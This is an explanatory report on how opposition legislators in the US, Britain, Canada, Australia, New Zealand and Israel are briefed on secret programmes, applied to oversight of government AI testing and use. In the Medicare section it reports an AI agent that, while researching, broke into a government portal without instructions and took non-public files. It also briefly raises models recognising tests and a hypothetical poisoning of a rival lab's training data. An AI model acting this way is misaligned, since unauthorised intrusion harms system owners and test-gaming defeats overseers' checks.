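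Controlled access programmes are the intelligence agencies' most tightly held work. The Director of National Intelligence must brief the intelligence and appropriations committees and the four party leaders on each programme at least twice a year, and whenever any of those committees or leaders asks. This requirement is unusually strong because a minority leader can demand a briefing without anyone else's agreement. No such statute required the administration to grant Schumer's September request for a classified session for all senators.

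In other departments, a separate section of the U.S. Code requires officials to give notice of a new special access programme and then wait 30 days. The notice goes to the party leaders, the committees that oversee the department, and the Senate homeland security and House oversight committees. Since 2022, another section has covered similar sensitive programmes elsewhere in the government, including any that the president orders. Officials must notify both minority leaders 30 days before such a programme begins, and may not spend money on it until they have briefed the leaders. That section would probably apply if the new Super Intelligence Force ran a secret programme from the White House.

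### Military cyber operations

Congress usually receives notice of military cyber operations after they happen. Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to notify the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". All members of those committees are entitled to the notice, so many more Democrats learn of such an operation than of a restricted covert action, but usually too late to argue against it.

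An operation counts as sensitive only if the armed forces carry it out, it is intended to have a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation or a country (including that country's armed forces and proxies), and it takes place outside openly acknowledged hostilities. It must also carry at least a medium risk of an outcome such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection, although the secretary can add other operations he considers appropriate. Both attacks and defensive operations can qualify. Covert actions do not, because they have their own notice rules, and neither do training exercises held with the consent of the countries affected.

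The neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, on cyber weapons, entitles the committees to the combined results of legal reviews every quarter and to written notice within 48 hours when the military uses an approved weapon. Another section requires the Pentagon to brief them each quarter on its operations in cyberspace, including clandestine ones. That briefing is useful because it covers operations that fall below the threshold for individual notice.

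### Why staff need clearances and members do not

Members of Congress must meet the Constitution's age, citizenship and residence requirements, but they do not need a security clearance. If they did, the executive could choose its own overseers by refusing to clear its critics. Members must still have a need to know the information and follow the rules of their chamber. House members take a secrecy oath before they see classified material.

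Unlike members of Congress, their staff are unelected, and executive officials must investigate and clear them. A 1991 provision printed with section 3092 reflects this difference by allowing the intelligence committees to share certain records with "any other Member of Congress and appropriately cleared staff". A clearance can take months, and a frontier AI specialist may well have foreign colleagues or shares in a developer that slow it down further. The Gang of Eight clause lists only members of Congress, so their aides have no right to attend those briefings.

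By custom, officials brief an even smaller group, the Gang of Four, on sensitive intelligence that is not covert action. The group consists of the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service (2019) describes these briefings as oral, with no written record and no note-taking. One or two senior staff members could attend similar briefings before the committees existed, but observers at the time said those briefings were often cursory.

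This format is especially unsuitable for briefings on AI testing. Suppose an NSA official tells a ranking member that a new model fell short of the threshold for a covered frontier model. To judge that claim, she would need to know how many attempts the testers allowed, which tools the model had, whether its safeguards were switched off and whether it might have recognised that it was being tested. She may not think to ask about these if she has no technical training, and she can't consult an adviser afterwards. Six months later, with no notes, she may be unable to tell whether the agency has changed the test. Officials could still truthfully say that they had informed the opposition, even though she couldn't check anything they told her.

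### Four AI programmes under these laws

None of the notice rules described so far mentions AI, so each programme has to fit a category that Congress wrote for something else.

The law is unclear on whether the NSA's classified benchmark counts as an intelligence activity. If it does, both committees are entitled to regular information about it and to documents they request. The statute says only that intelligence activities include covert action and financial intelligence. The benchmark presumably draws on the agency's knowledge of how to break into computers, which supports treating it as an intelligence activity. But the administration could argue that testing an American company's product is ordinary cybersecurity work, which the NSA also does. The committees have the better argument, since the order puts the agency's director in charge of designating models.

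If the NSA has made the benchmark a controlled access programme, each party leader clearly has the right to demand a briefing. Classification alone does not create that right. Opposition members often learn of a new programme when an agency asks for money, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations. Congress therefore had no new budget request to question.

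Developers may have more freedom to tell Congress about the benchmark than they realise. Under the U.S. Code, secrecy agreements for people outside government who work on an intelligence or intelligence-related activity must forbid them to disclose classified information without authorisation. The agreements must also state that they do not bar disclosures to Congress. If the benchmark is an intelligence activity, a company's cleared engineer has a respectable argument for telling the intelligence committees about a test result without the agency's permission. She would still want a lawyer's advice, because the executive might read the clause more narrowly.

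The clearest case is a military cyber operation carried out with AI agents. If Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, used agents to disable a foreign government's servers outside an acknowledged conflict, and the risk were medium or higher, section 395 would require the administration to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours. The notice would not have to mention that software made the decisions. The 48 hours start when the operation ends, which may be hard to determine if agents stay in a network for months. The section might not cover an attack on a criminal gang with no link to a foreign state.

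AI agents could also make an operation notifiable by accident. An operation that planners rated as low-risk is still notifiable if it causes medium or high collateral effects, as it might if agents spread beyond their target. A committee with cleared technical staff could use the quarterly briefing to ask how often that has happened.

The administration usually has no legal duty to give any congressional committee the results of an evaluation by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, because the centre is neither an intelligence agency nor part of the Pentagon. The exception is work that the department runs as a special access programme. In June, Hickok cited reports that the administration had asked the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. An unpublished report with no special secrecy can therefore be harder for the opposition to learn about than a tightly restricted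 one. Congress can still request or subpoena documents, but it has to know what to ask for.

A covert programme against a foreign developer could trigger the strictest rules. Suppose the CIA secretly corrupted a Chinese laboratory's training data so that its next model failed. This would be an attempt to influence economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the US role, so it would require a finding and, normally, advance notice to at least the Gang of Eight. The president would also have to state in the finding whether any outside party other than a government contractor would take part, which could reveal an American AI company's involvement. If the CIA later replaced human operators with autonomous agents, the president might have to report that as a significant change.

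A small change in the operation's purpose, or in which agency runs it, could put it in a different legal category. Stealing the laboratory's model to study it would be intelligence collection, which the covert action law excludes. Officials might describe an effort to stop the laboratory from copying American models as traditional counter-intelligence, which the law also excludes. If Cyber Command carried out the sabotage, officials could rely on a 2018 law that treats clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity. Democrats on the defence committees would then probably hear about the attack within two days of it, whereas a covert action finding would normally reach the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees before the attack. An administration that wanted to avoid an argument beforehand would therefore have a reason to use the military.

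### AI clauses in recent authorisation acts

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, usually with the intelligence authorisation act attached, and recent defence acts require some reporting on AI. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise that directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 set up a Pentagon steering committee on future AI, which must report its findings to the defence committees. These clauses give Democrats on those committees regular information about military AI, but they don't cover the NSA's designations of commercial models.

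The two intelligence committees approved their fiscal 2027 proposals as bills, which bind nobody unless both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. The Senate committee approved its version by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the committee, won provisions on transparency in the agencies' use of AI, "including in decisions with potentially lethal consequences", according to his office's announcement, *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. A minority member was thus able to add reporting duties to a bill that the Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, sponsored.

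The House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its own version on 20 July. The bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and give their inspector general new powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would also significantly increase funding for frontier models in intelligence collection and cyber operations. The committee debated the bill behind closed doors.

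Part of each intelligence act is secret as well. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* explains that a classified schedule of spending has the same legal status as public law once the act passes. Any senator may read the annex that contains the schedule, subject to Senate and committee rules. So a Democratic senator outside the intelligence committee could look up the agencies' proposed spending on a classified AI programme, if the annex lists it and she knows to look there.

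### When an administration holds back

Three military operations tested the notice rules during Trump's second term. American forces struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, later that year attacked boats that officials said were carrying drugs, and in January 2026 captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. Democrats complained each time that officials had told them late or not at all, and said that an October briefing on the boat strikes had been only for Republican senators. It is difficult to establish who was told what. The president must record which members receive a covert action finding and when, but that duty does not cover open military strikes.

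Even if the complaints are accurate, they do not necessarily show that anyone broke the law. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* requires written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours after such an operation, not before it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", but its required written report goes to the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore, both normally from the majority party. No rule stops officials from giving one party an extra briefing, as long as the committees still receive what the statutes require. A covert element in any of the operations would have required a finding and a report to the intelligence committees, at the latest "in a timely fashion".

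There is better evidence of interruptions afterwards. Reuters, citing eight current and former officials, reported that the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had twice temporarily stopped providing intelligence to Congress. This happened after the Iran strikes and again after Maduro's capture, according to 1news.az's *U.S. intelligence agencies have reduced the sharing of intelligence with Congress*, which relays the story. HeadTopics' *US Intelligence Sharing Slows Amid CIA-ODNI Turf War Under Gabbard* adds that the first interruption was brief. An official in Gabbard's office replied that the number of assessments was close to its historical trend.

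The sources attributed the wider slowdown to a feud between Gabbard's office and the CIA, and the reports do not suggest that only Democrats lost access. The duty to keep the committees "currently" informed has no deadline, so it is hard to say how long an administration can stay silent before breaking it. The sources also said that some analysts avoided conclusions the White House would dislike. If so, an opposition member could receive every report on time and still be poorly informed.

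Congress itself sometimes keeps members out of closed sessions. House Republicans excluded the Intelligence Committee from the closed session with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, leaving only the Foreign Affairs and China committees. Solender and Curi (2026) report in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out* that Himes wanted to attend and that Democrats had no part in the decision. He argued that his committee was best placed to ask how advanced chips had reached China because it received regular intelligence briefings. The notice statutes did not help him because they bind the executive, not companies or committee chairmen.

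Democrats will control such decisions in the House from January. Jeffries also plans a select committee on AI, but none of these statutes mentions one. Unless Congress amends the law, the administration will not have to notify the new committee automatically, and its members will depend on requests, subpoenas and whatever the intelligence and defence committees agree to share.

### The president's argument and Congress's reply

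Presidents of both parties have claimed that the Constitution gives them some control over secrets that Congress cannot take away. They argue that a president cannot command the armed forces or conduct diplomacy if he must reveal every plan to people who may disclose it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a worker denied a clearance at a submarine base, the Supreme Court wrote that the president's authority over access to national security information comes mainly from his role as commander in chief. In 1986, after the secret sale of arms to Iran, the Justice Department had argued that the duty to give "timely" notice left the president almost complete freedom to decide when to give it.

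Congress rewrote the covert action law in 1991 but kept the word "timely". President George H. W. Bush told the committees that he expected to give any late notice within a few days, but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer. The present statute sets out what the president must do when he has not given advance notice, and does not mention any constitutional power to withhold it. *Sensitive Covert Actions* (2009) goes further than this text by treating the statute as recognising such a power, subject to conditions.

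Congress replies that the Constitution lets it raise armies, make rules for them and decide what the government may spend, and that it can't use those powers sensibly on programmes it doesn't know about. *Egan* concerned an employee and a personnel board, not a committee of Congress, and the Court qualified its deference with the words "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The notice statutes are such provisions. The president's argument is strongest for an imminent raid, while Congress's reply is strong for a testing programme such as the NSA's benchmark, which lasts for years and puts no troops in danger.

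Courts have seldom settled these disputes, and the notice sections themselves set no penalty for an official who ignores them. Congress mostly has to enforce those sections through hearings, delays to nominations and conditions on funding. In 2027 Democrats could write a clause into the annual defence bill that stops funding for the benchmark until the NSA briefs both intelligence committees. Trump could veto the bill, and the Democrats' new majorities fall well short of the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override him, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

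## How are opposition leaders briefed in parliamentary countries?

Parliamentary governments brief some opposition politicians through intelligence committees, much as the United States does, but they also brief the leader of the opposition directly. In Britain and Canada the government can choose whether to give this briefing, while in Australia, New Zealand and Israel the law requires it. The difference is smaller in practice, because British briefings can become routine and the legal duties are often vague.

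### How Privy Council terms work in Britain

British ministers share secrets with opposition politicians on "Privy Council terms", a convention based on an old oath. The Privy Council is formally a body of advisers to the monarch. According to the Institute for Government's *Privy council*, it had 735 members in February 2024, up from 320 in 1952, and most play no active part in its work.

The monarch appoints privy counsellors for life, on the prime minister's advice. All cabinet ministers join, and by convention so do the leader of the opposition and a few other senior opposition politicians. New members swear or affirm that they will keep secret whatever the Council discusses, in wording that the Privy Council Office's *History* traces back to Tudor times.

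Membership of the Privy Council does not entitle anyone to a briefing. Ministers decide whether to offer one, to whom and about what. A politician may decline, but one who accepts agrees to keep the contents confidential. The Privy Council Office's FAQ page, *Can I complain to the Privy Council about a Chartered Body?*, says that there is no formal guidance on these briefings and that there are "no special requirements". The convention therefore has no fixed rules on vetting, taking notes or bringing an adviser. A chief of staff will not normally have taken the Privy Council oath, and can attend only if the government agrees.

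The office also describes such briefings as rare, but David Lammy, then Labour's shadow foreign secretary, gave a different impression in September 2023. He told the BBC that the opposition got "routine briefings from the security services" and also heard about matters of major concern on Privy Council terms. The Independent's *Starmer informed 'months ago' of 'Chinese Spy' arrest, Lammy suggests* reports that Labour had learned of an alleged Chinese spy in Parliament many months before the public did. Both accounts can be true if most contact with the security services takes place outside the convention.

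The same case shows that Privy Council membership gives politicians little access to secret information unless they are invited to a briefing. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader and a privy counsellor, had to ask in the House of Commons when the foreign secretary had learned about the alleged spy, even though his own party was in power. Twenty years earlier, as leader of the opposition, he had met Tony Blair to discuss the evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. That evidence turned out to be wrong, and the convention gave him no way to have it checked.

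In February 2025 an MP asked the government which topics it had offered to brief opposition privy counsellors on over the previous 36 months, a period that covered both Conservative and Labour governments. Lucy Powell, the Leader of the House, replied that the information was "not held centrally" and that ministers decided case by case, according to Parallel Parliament's *Privy Council* (2025). Departments may well keep their own notes, but without a central list Parliament cannot tell whether one government briefs its opponents less than the last one did, or which subjects it avoids.

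### Ed Miliband in 2013 and Jeremy Corbyn in 2018

Two Labour leaders reportedly received very different treatment. In August 2013, after a chemical attack on civilians in Syria, David Cameron wanted Parliament to support military action there. He invited Ed Miliband and Miliband's chief of staff, Tim Livesey, into his office for a full briefing.

After Sergei Skripal, a former double agent, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury in March 2018, Theresa May's government offered the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn, a briefing on Privy Council terms, but he did not get the same detail as the prime minister. Neither he nor his chief of staff, Karie Murphy, was invited to the National Security Council, where ministers discuss such events. This account comes from The Times, as reported in PoliticsHome's *Jeremy Corbyn 'not given full access to top secret information Salisbury poisoning'*,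 and Downing Street refused to comment on it.

The two cases are not fully comparable, because the report measures Corbyn's access against May's but does not establish that Miliband saw everything Cameron had seen. A plausible reason for the difference is that Cameron hoped to win Miliband's support in a vote. Labour voted against the government's motion, and the Commons rejected it. May could expel Russian diplomats without a vote, so she had less to gain from persuading Corbyn. She may also have trusted Corbyn less than Cameron trusted Miliband.

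If that explanation is right, a British government would be most willing to share AI secrets when it needed opposition votes, for example to pass emergency powers over a dangerous model. It would have much less reason to brief an opposition leader who wanted to know whether the government's tests of such models were any good.

### Canada's proposal to swear in or clear party leaders

Canada also has a Privy Council. The Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, proposed a more systematic version of the British convention in a memorandum to Justin Trudeau, *National Security Briefings to Opposition Leaders*. A public inquiry into foreign interference released the memorandum in 2024. It is undated, but it mentions calls for such an inquiry, which suggests that officials wrote it in the first half of 2023.

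Officials suggested that Trudeau offer Privy Council membership to the leaders of all recognised parties in the House of Commons. Each leader would take the oath, attend a talk on security and sign a confidentiality agreement. The security agencies could then brief them at Secret level. Leaders might also need a formal security clearance for Top Secret briefings. Any leader who did not want to join the Privy Council could apply for a clearance instead.

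The two routes involve different checks. Before someone joins the Privy Council, officials look for anything that might damage the person's reputation, but the prime minister may go ahead with the appointment whatever they find. For a security clearance, officials assess the person's loyalty to Canada. A leader who chose the clearance would therefore depend less on the prime minister's goodwill, but would have to let government officials judge their loyalty.

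Offering opposition leaders membership of the Privy Council would have changed little in practice. Pierre Poilievre, the leader of the official opposition, was already a privy councillor because he had been a minister, and officials correctly expected him to refuse secret briefings. They also doubted that Yves-François Blanchet, whose Bloc Québécois wants Quebec to leave Canada, would accept a title from the Crown. They would therefore probably need to swear in only Jagmeet Singh, the leader of the New Democratic Party.

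Officials warned Trudeau that a leader who had taken the oath and been vetted could still use the information for partisan purposes, but they advised him to make the offer to every opposition leader. The released copy does not record his decision.

The briefings had a rather narrow purpose. Officials wanted to tell leaders about foreign interference, violent extremism and similar threats, partly so that leaders could protect themselves and their parties. A leader could learn a lot about what hostile states were doing without hearing much about the work of Canadian agencies. The same approach to AI might produce a briefing on foreign deepfakes but not on how the government tests or uses frontier models.

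The inquiry, led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue, published its final report in January 2025. It recommended encouraging the leaders of all parties in the House of Commons to obtain Top Secret clearances soon after becoming leader. A leader who already has a clearance can be briefed on an emergency the day it happens. But a clearance only makes a leader eligible for briefings, and the government still decides whether to share anything.

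### The duty on agency heads in Australia and New Zealand

Australian law requires the officials who run the intelligence agencies to keep the opposition leader informed. Under section 21 of the *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979*, the head of ASIO, the domestic security service, "shall consult regularly" with the opposition's leader in the lower house and keep them informed on "matters relating to security".

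The *Intelligence Services Act 2001* imposes almost the same duty on the heads of two other agencies. Section 19 covers the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS), which spies abroad, and section 27D covers the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to defend Australian networks. Each head must keep the leader of the opposition informed on matters relating to their own agency, whereas ASIO's head has to cover security in general. The prime minister must also consult the leader of the opposition before recommending anyone to run ASIS or ASD.

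An Australian parliamentary committee that examined the 2001 bill saw an argument for telling the opposition leader less about ASIS than about ASIO, the domestic security agency, because ASIS worked overseas. The committee found that argument less persuasive as more Australians travelled and did business abroad, and recommended the same briefing arrangements for both agencies.

In New Zealand, section 20 of the *Intelligence and Security Act 2017* requires the directors-general of both intelligence agencies, the Security Intelligence Service and the Government Communications Security Bureau, to "regularly consult the Leader of the Opposition" about matters relating to their agency's functions. Section 18 requires them to take all reasonable steps to keep their agency politically neutral. An earlier law on the Security Intelligence Service put the two duties in the same section. The connection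 makes sense because a governing party will find it harder to use an agency against its rivals if the agency's head regularly has to consult the rivals' leader.

New Zealanders can also ask whether the briefings take place. In *Briefings to the leader of the opposition*, Harris used the country's freedom of information law in 2014 to request the date and length of every consultation in the past year. The Security Intelligence Service answered after its deadline, explaining that it had needed to consult others. Harris had not asked for the topics because he assumed the service would withhold them. His request suggests that an agency can disclose how often it gives briefings without revealing their contents.

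The Australian and New Zealand duties have gaps. None of these sections defines "regularly", sets a deadline for reporting an incident, or entitles the leader to see documents or bring a technical adviser. They also contain no penalty for an agency head who says very little. Their main advantage over Privy Council terms is that the leader does not have to wait for the prime minister to offer a briefing.

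### The duty on Israel's prime minister

Israel's prime minister must personally brief the opposition leader at least once a month under a law enacted in 2000, Ynet reports. The prime minister's military secretary usually attends, and the meetings deal only with sensitive security matters. Yair Lapid's first regular briefing from Benjamin Netanyahu lasted about an hour, according to The Jerusalem Post.

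The two men have since been on both sides of this arrangement. In 2022, when Lapid was prime minister and Netanyahu led the opposition, they argued about how Netanyahu should receive his updates. The Times of Israel's *Lapid invites Netanyahu for security briefing as the 2 haggle over procedure* reports that Lapid invited him to the prime minister's office for what his spokesperson called the accepted form of briefing. Lahav Harkov reported in The Jerusalem Post that Netanyahu met Lapid on 7 August that year for a briefing on a military operation then under way.

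After Netanyahu returned to office, Lapid had trouble getting briefings from him. During American negotiations with Iran, Lapid went two months without a briefing after one on 15 April, and Netanyahu's office did not respond to several requests for another. As opposition leader and a former prime minister, Lapid still had access to raw intelligence, but he could not question the head of government about it, which is the purpose of the meetings.

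Israel's monthly deadline makes a missed briefing easy to prove, whereas an Australian opposition leader who had heard nothing for two months would have to argue about the meaning of "regularly". But the Israeli law relies on the prime minister, who has the strongest motive to withhold information from a rival. An Australian agency head will usually have less at stake in the next election. None of these countries requires officials to brief the opposition leader at fixed intervals.

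### The Medicare breach in Australia

An AI incident in 2026 tested the Australian duty. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, but this is probably a mistake, since government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* place it in June.

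OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, informed ASD at 5.26pm and took the portal offline about half an hour later.

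Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, learned of the breach on 17 September. On 19 September, her office told the offices of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, his deputy and four other members of the government. Australia's AI Safety Institute found out the same day. Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September.

In the timeline, officials informed only members of the government up to 19 September. There seems to be no public record of when the leader of the opposition learned of the breach, or whether anyone warned the leader privately before the press conference. Officials may have done so without publicising it.

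The law did not clearly require anyone to brief the opposition leader on the breach. ASD's head learned of it nine days before Albanese announced it, and ASD was working on the case for most of that time. Section 27D, which requires ASD's head to consult the leader "regularly", therefore offered an obvious way to inform the leader, but it probably allows an agency head to wait for the next meeting. ASIO's duty to consult covers security in general, but its Act defines security through threats such as espionage, sabotage and foreign interference. An American company's AI agent that broke in without instructions does not fit that definition well. The sections on consulting the leader do not apply to Services Australia or the AI Safety Institute.

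Officials had some reason to be cautious. They rated the incident as low-impact, and the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. Once the portal was offline, though, hackers could have done little with a leak. In the emails, government staff also worried about publicity, particularly that OpenAI might announce the breach first. The head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

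An opposition leader told in confidence on 15 September could not have used the information in public straight away, but could have asked ASD's head why Australian agencies had not noticed the break-in for almost three months. The government later made that question part of its own inquiry. Albanese also set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The taskforce would be a sensible body to decide when the opposition should be told about the next incident.

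Much of the detail became public through an ordinary parliamentary request. Fatima Payman, a senator who left the governing Labor Party in 2024, asked for the government's correspondence, and Gallagher released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. The release came two months after the announcement, but anyone could read the documents and Payman was free to discuss them.

### Briefings on frontier models

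The Medicare breach reached ASD because it was a cyber incident, but routine testing of frontier models may never reach an intelligence agency. Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department, so its findings fall outside the duties of the three agency heads. If ASD tested how well a model could break into computers, its director-general would have to keep the leader of the opposition informed in general terms, but these laws would not require anyone to mention the same test if the institute ran it. New Zealand's communications bureau has cybersecurity among its functions, so section 20 should cover any such tests it runs.

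The Israeli meetings are limited by subject rather than by agency. A prime minister could reasonably treat military use of AI as a sensitive security matter, but could almost as easily leave out model testing. The Canadian memorandum mentions "other national security threats", which might include AI, but does not commit the government to brief anyone about frontier models.

Briefings on Privy Council terms are more flexible, because the convention is not tied to particular agencies or subjects. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the science department, and a minister could brief the leader of the opposition on its unpublished results without changing any law. It is unclear whether a minister in Britain or Canada has offered such a briefing. In Britain this would be hard to establish from official records, since the government keeps no central list of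 briefings, and Labour's policy in opposition was not to comment on those it had received. Ministers could publish a yearly list of the subjects on which they had offered briefings, leaving out any too sensitive to name. An entry for AI would show that a briefing had been offered without disclosing test results.

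## Which other opposition politicians are let in, and who decides?

Most opposition politicians who regularly see secret papers sit on a small parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, and are not party leaders. The rules for appointing members determine whether a government can keep its critics off the committee.

### How five committees fill their seats

| Committee | Who chooses the members | Who can block a candidate | Are members vetted? | Do small parties get a seat? |
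|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | The prime minister nominates, and each House appoints | The prime minister or a majority of the House | Not required by statute | The third-largest party usually does |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP) | The cabinet, on the prime minister's recommendation | The prime minister, or officials who refuse a clearance | Yes | Not guaranteed, but some have had one |
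| Australia: Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Government leaders nominate, and each house appoints | The government leader or a majority of the house | No | Rarely |
| Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | Parties propose, and the Bundestag elects | A majority of the Bundestag | No | Only if other parties vote for them |
| Netherlands: Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services | Party leaders sit because of their office | Nobody, for an individual leader | No | Depends on how many leaders the lower house admits |

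In Britain, under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the prime minister must consult the leader of the opposition before nominating anyone to the Intelligence and Security Committee, but need not follow the advice. The committee's nine members come from both Houses and cannot be ministers. *Civil Society*, a chapter in a British review of surveillance law, records campaigners' long-standing concern that the prime minister's role leaves the committee too exposed to government pressure.

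The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Press Notice Following the Committee's Meeting with the Prime Minister* (2025) lists nine members, of whom five are Labour, two are Conservative, one is a Liberal Democrat and one is a peer without a party. The Scottish National Party had a seat on the committee until the 2024 election, when the Liberal Democrats replaced it as the third-largest party in the Commons. Reform UK, which had only a handful of MPs but led many national polls in 2025, had no seat. A party with a real chance of winning the next election could therefore take office without any members who had inside knowledge of the agencies' work.

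The prime minister does not choose the committee's chair. In July 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to be chair, but another Conservative, Julian Lewis, won with the votes of the opposition members. The Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary party, but he remained chair. Grayling left the committee the following month, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Committee Membership*.

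A prime minister can also delay nominations. Every member loses their seat when Parliament is dissolved, and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) records that the old committee ended on 30 May 2024 and the new one began on 16 December, a gap of more than six months. A new government that wanted to start an AI programme without scrutiny could simply delay its nominations.

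Statute does not bar shadow ministers, who speak for the opposition on subjects such as defence or technology, from the British committee, but they seldom sit on it. Maria Eagle, a Labour MP, gave notice in September 2023 that she would leave the committee, just after she became a shadow defence minister, and she was not replaced until the following January. As a result, classified material usually goes to opposition backbenchers and not to the shadow minister who may soon run the policy. Ministers can brief shadow ministers on Privy Council terms, but they don't have to.

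Canada gives the prime minister more power over members. The cabinet can dismiss a member of NSICOP at any time, and each member must obtain and keep a security clearance. The prime minister must consult an opposition MP's party leader before recommending that MP. Small parties have done fairly well under this system, and members of both the New Democratic Party and the separatist Bloc Québécois have served. An opposition party can also refuse to take part. The Conservatives withdrew their members in 2021 in a dispute over secret documents about a laboratory in Winnipeg.

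In Australia, the prime minister nominates the lower-house members of parliament's intelligence committee, and the government's leader in the Senate nominates the senators. Both must consult the other recognised parties, but Labor and the Liberal–National Coalition have held almost all the seats. One exception was Andrew Wilkie, an independent MP and former intelligence analyst, who joined in 2010, when a minority Labor government needed his vote.

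The Dutch arrangement gives a government the least say over which individual politicians are let in. Each party chooses its own leader, and the leader of a large enough party gets a seat even if other parties dislike them. Geert Wilders could therefore sit on the committee even while other parties refused to govern with his anti-immigration party. But party leaders have little time to read technical papers. The lower house also decides how many leaders qualify, so a majority can still keep out the smallest parties.

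### Parties and members kept out

The best-known ruling on excluding a party concerned the German Greens. After they entered the Bundestag in 1983, the majority left them off a five-member body that approved the intelligence services' secret budgets. In January 1986 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliamentary groups should normally share in such work, but that the majority could exclude the Greens for compelling reasons of secrecy. Two judges dissented. The case was about the budget body, not the control panel, but it established that a party has no absolute right to a seat where secrets are involved.

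A candidate for the control panel needs votes from a majority of all Bundestag members, which has meant 316 of 630 since the 2025 election. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 152 seats that year, and both of its candidates for the panel failed in June 2025. So did Heidi Reichinnek, a leader of the Left party, though no one had made security allegations against her as serious as those against the AfD. Because the vote is an election, members did not have to give reasons, so it is impossible to say how many were thinking about secrecy.

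The AfD is not automatically excluded from the panel. Roman Reusch, an AfD member and former prosecutor, served on it from 2018 to 2021. But the domestic intelligence service, which the panel oversees, has since classified the party as extremist, a label it is challenging in court. An AfD member of the panel would supervise the service that monitors the party and might learn how it does so.

In the United States, the Speaker appoints the members of the House Intelligence Committee, including those from the other party. In January 2023, the Republican Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, refused to seat two Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, whom their party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had nominated. McCarthy accused Schiff of misleading the public about Donald Trump and Russia. He objected to Swalwell because a suspected Chinese agent had cultivated him years earlier. Swalwell had broken off contact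 after the FBI warned him, and had not been charged with wrongdoing.

McCarthy could do this alone because the committee is a select committee. He needed a House vote to remove a Democrat from an ordinary standing committee. In the Senate, the minority leader in effect chooses the minority's members of the equivalent committee. Schiff moved to the Senate in 2024 and was one of the five senators who wrote to the administration about AI in August 2026.

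Speakers can also act against members of their own party. In January 2025 Mike Johnson removed Mike Turner, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, who had differed with some of Trump's allies over Ukraine and surveillance. If Jeffries becomes Speaker in January 2027, he will have the same power over Republicans. Democrats could give up that power by changing the House rules so that each party fills its own seats.

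### The condition attached to a Canadian seat

Canadian members take on an unusual legal risk in return for access. Parliamentary privilege normally lets MPs say anything in Parliament without fear of prosecution, but section 12 of the act that created NSICOP removes that protection from its members if they disclose secrets they learned through the committee. They could face up to 14 years in prison, according to Narcity's *Court affirms law curbing spy watchdog members*.

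Ryan Alford, a law professor at Lakehead University, challenged the section. He argued that freedom of speech in Parliament has constitutional status, so an ordinary statute could not limit it. An Ontario judge agreed, but the province's Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2024. On 1 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada dismissed Alford's appeal, with one judge dissenting (Mach, 2026, *SCC upholds limits on parliamentary privilege*). The majority held that Parliament may define its own privileges, including by narrowing them. The challenge had lasted eight years, according to the law firm BLG (2026).

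In an account published by Lakehead University, Alford, who was on the losing side, says that section 12 survived only because members volunteer for the committee, and that the ruling put no limits on what non-members can say in Parliament. An opposition party may therefore have to choose between putting its best AI critic on NSICOP and keeping that person free to speak.

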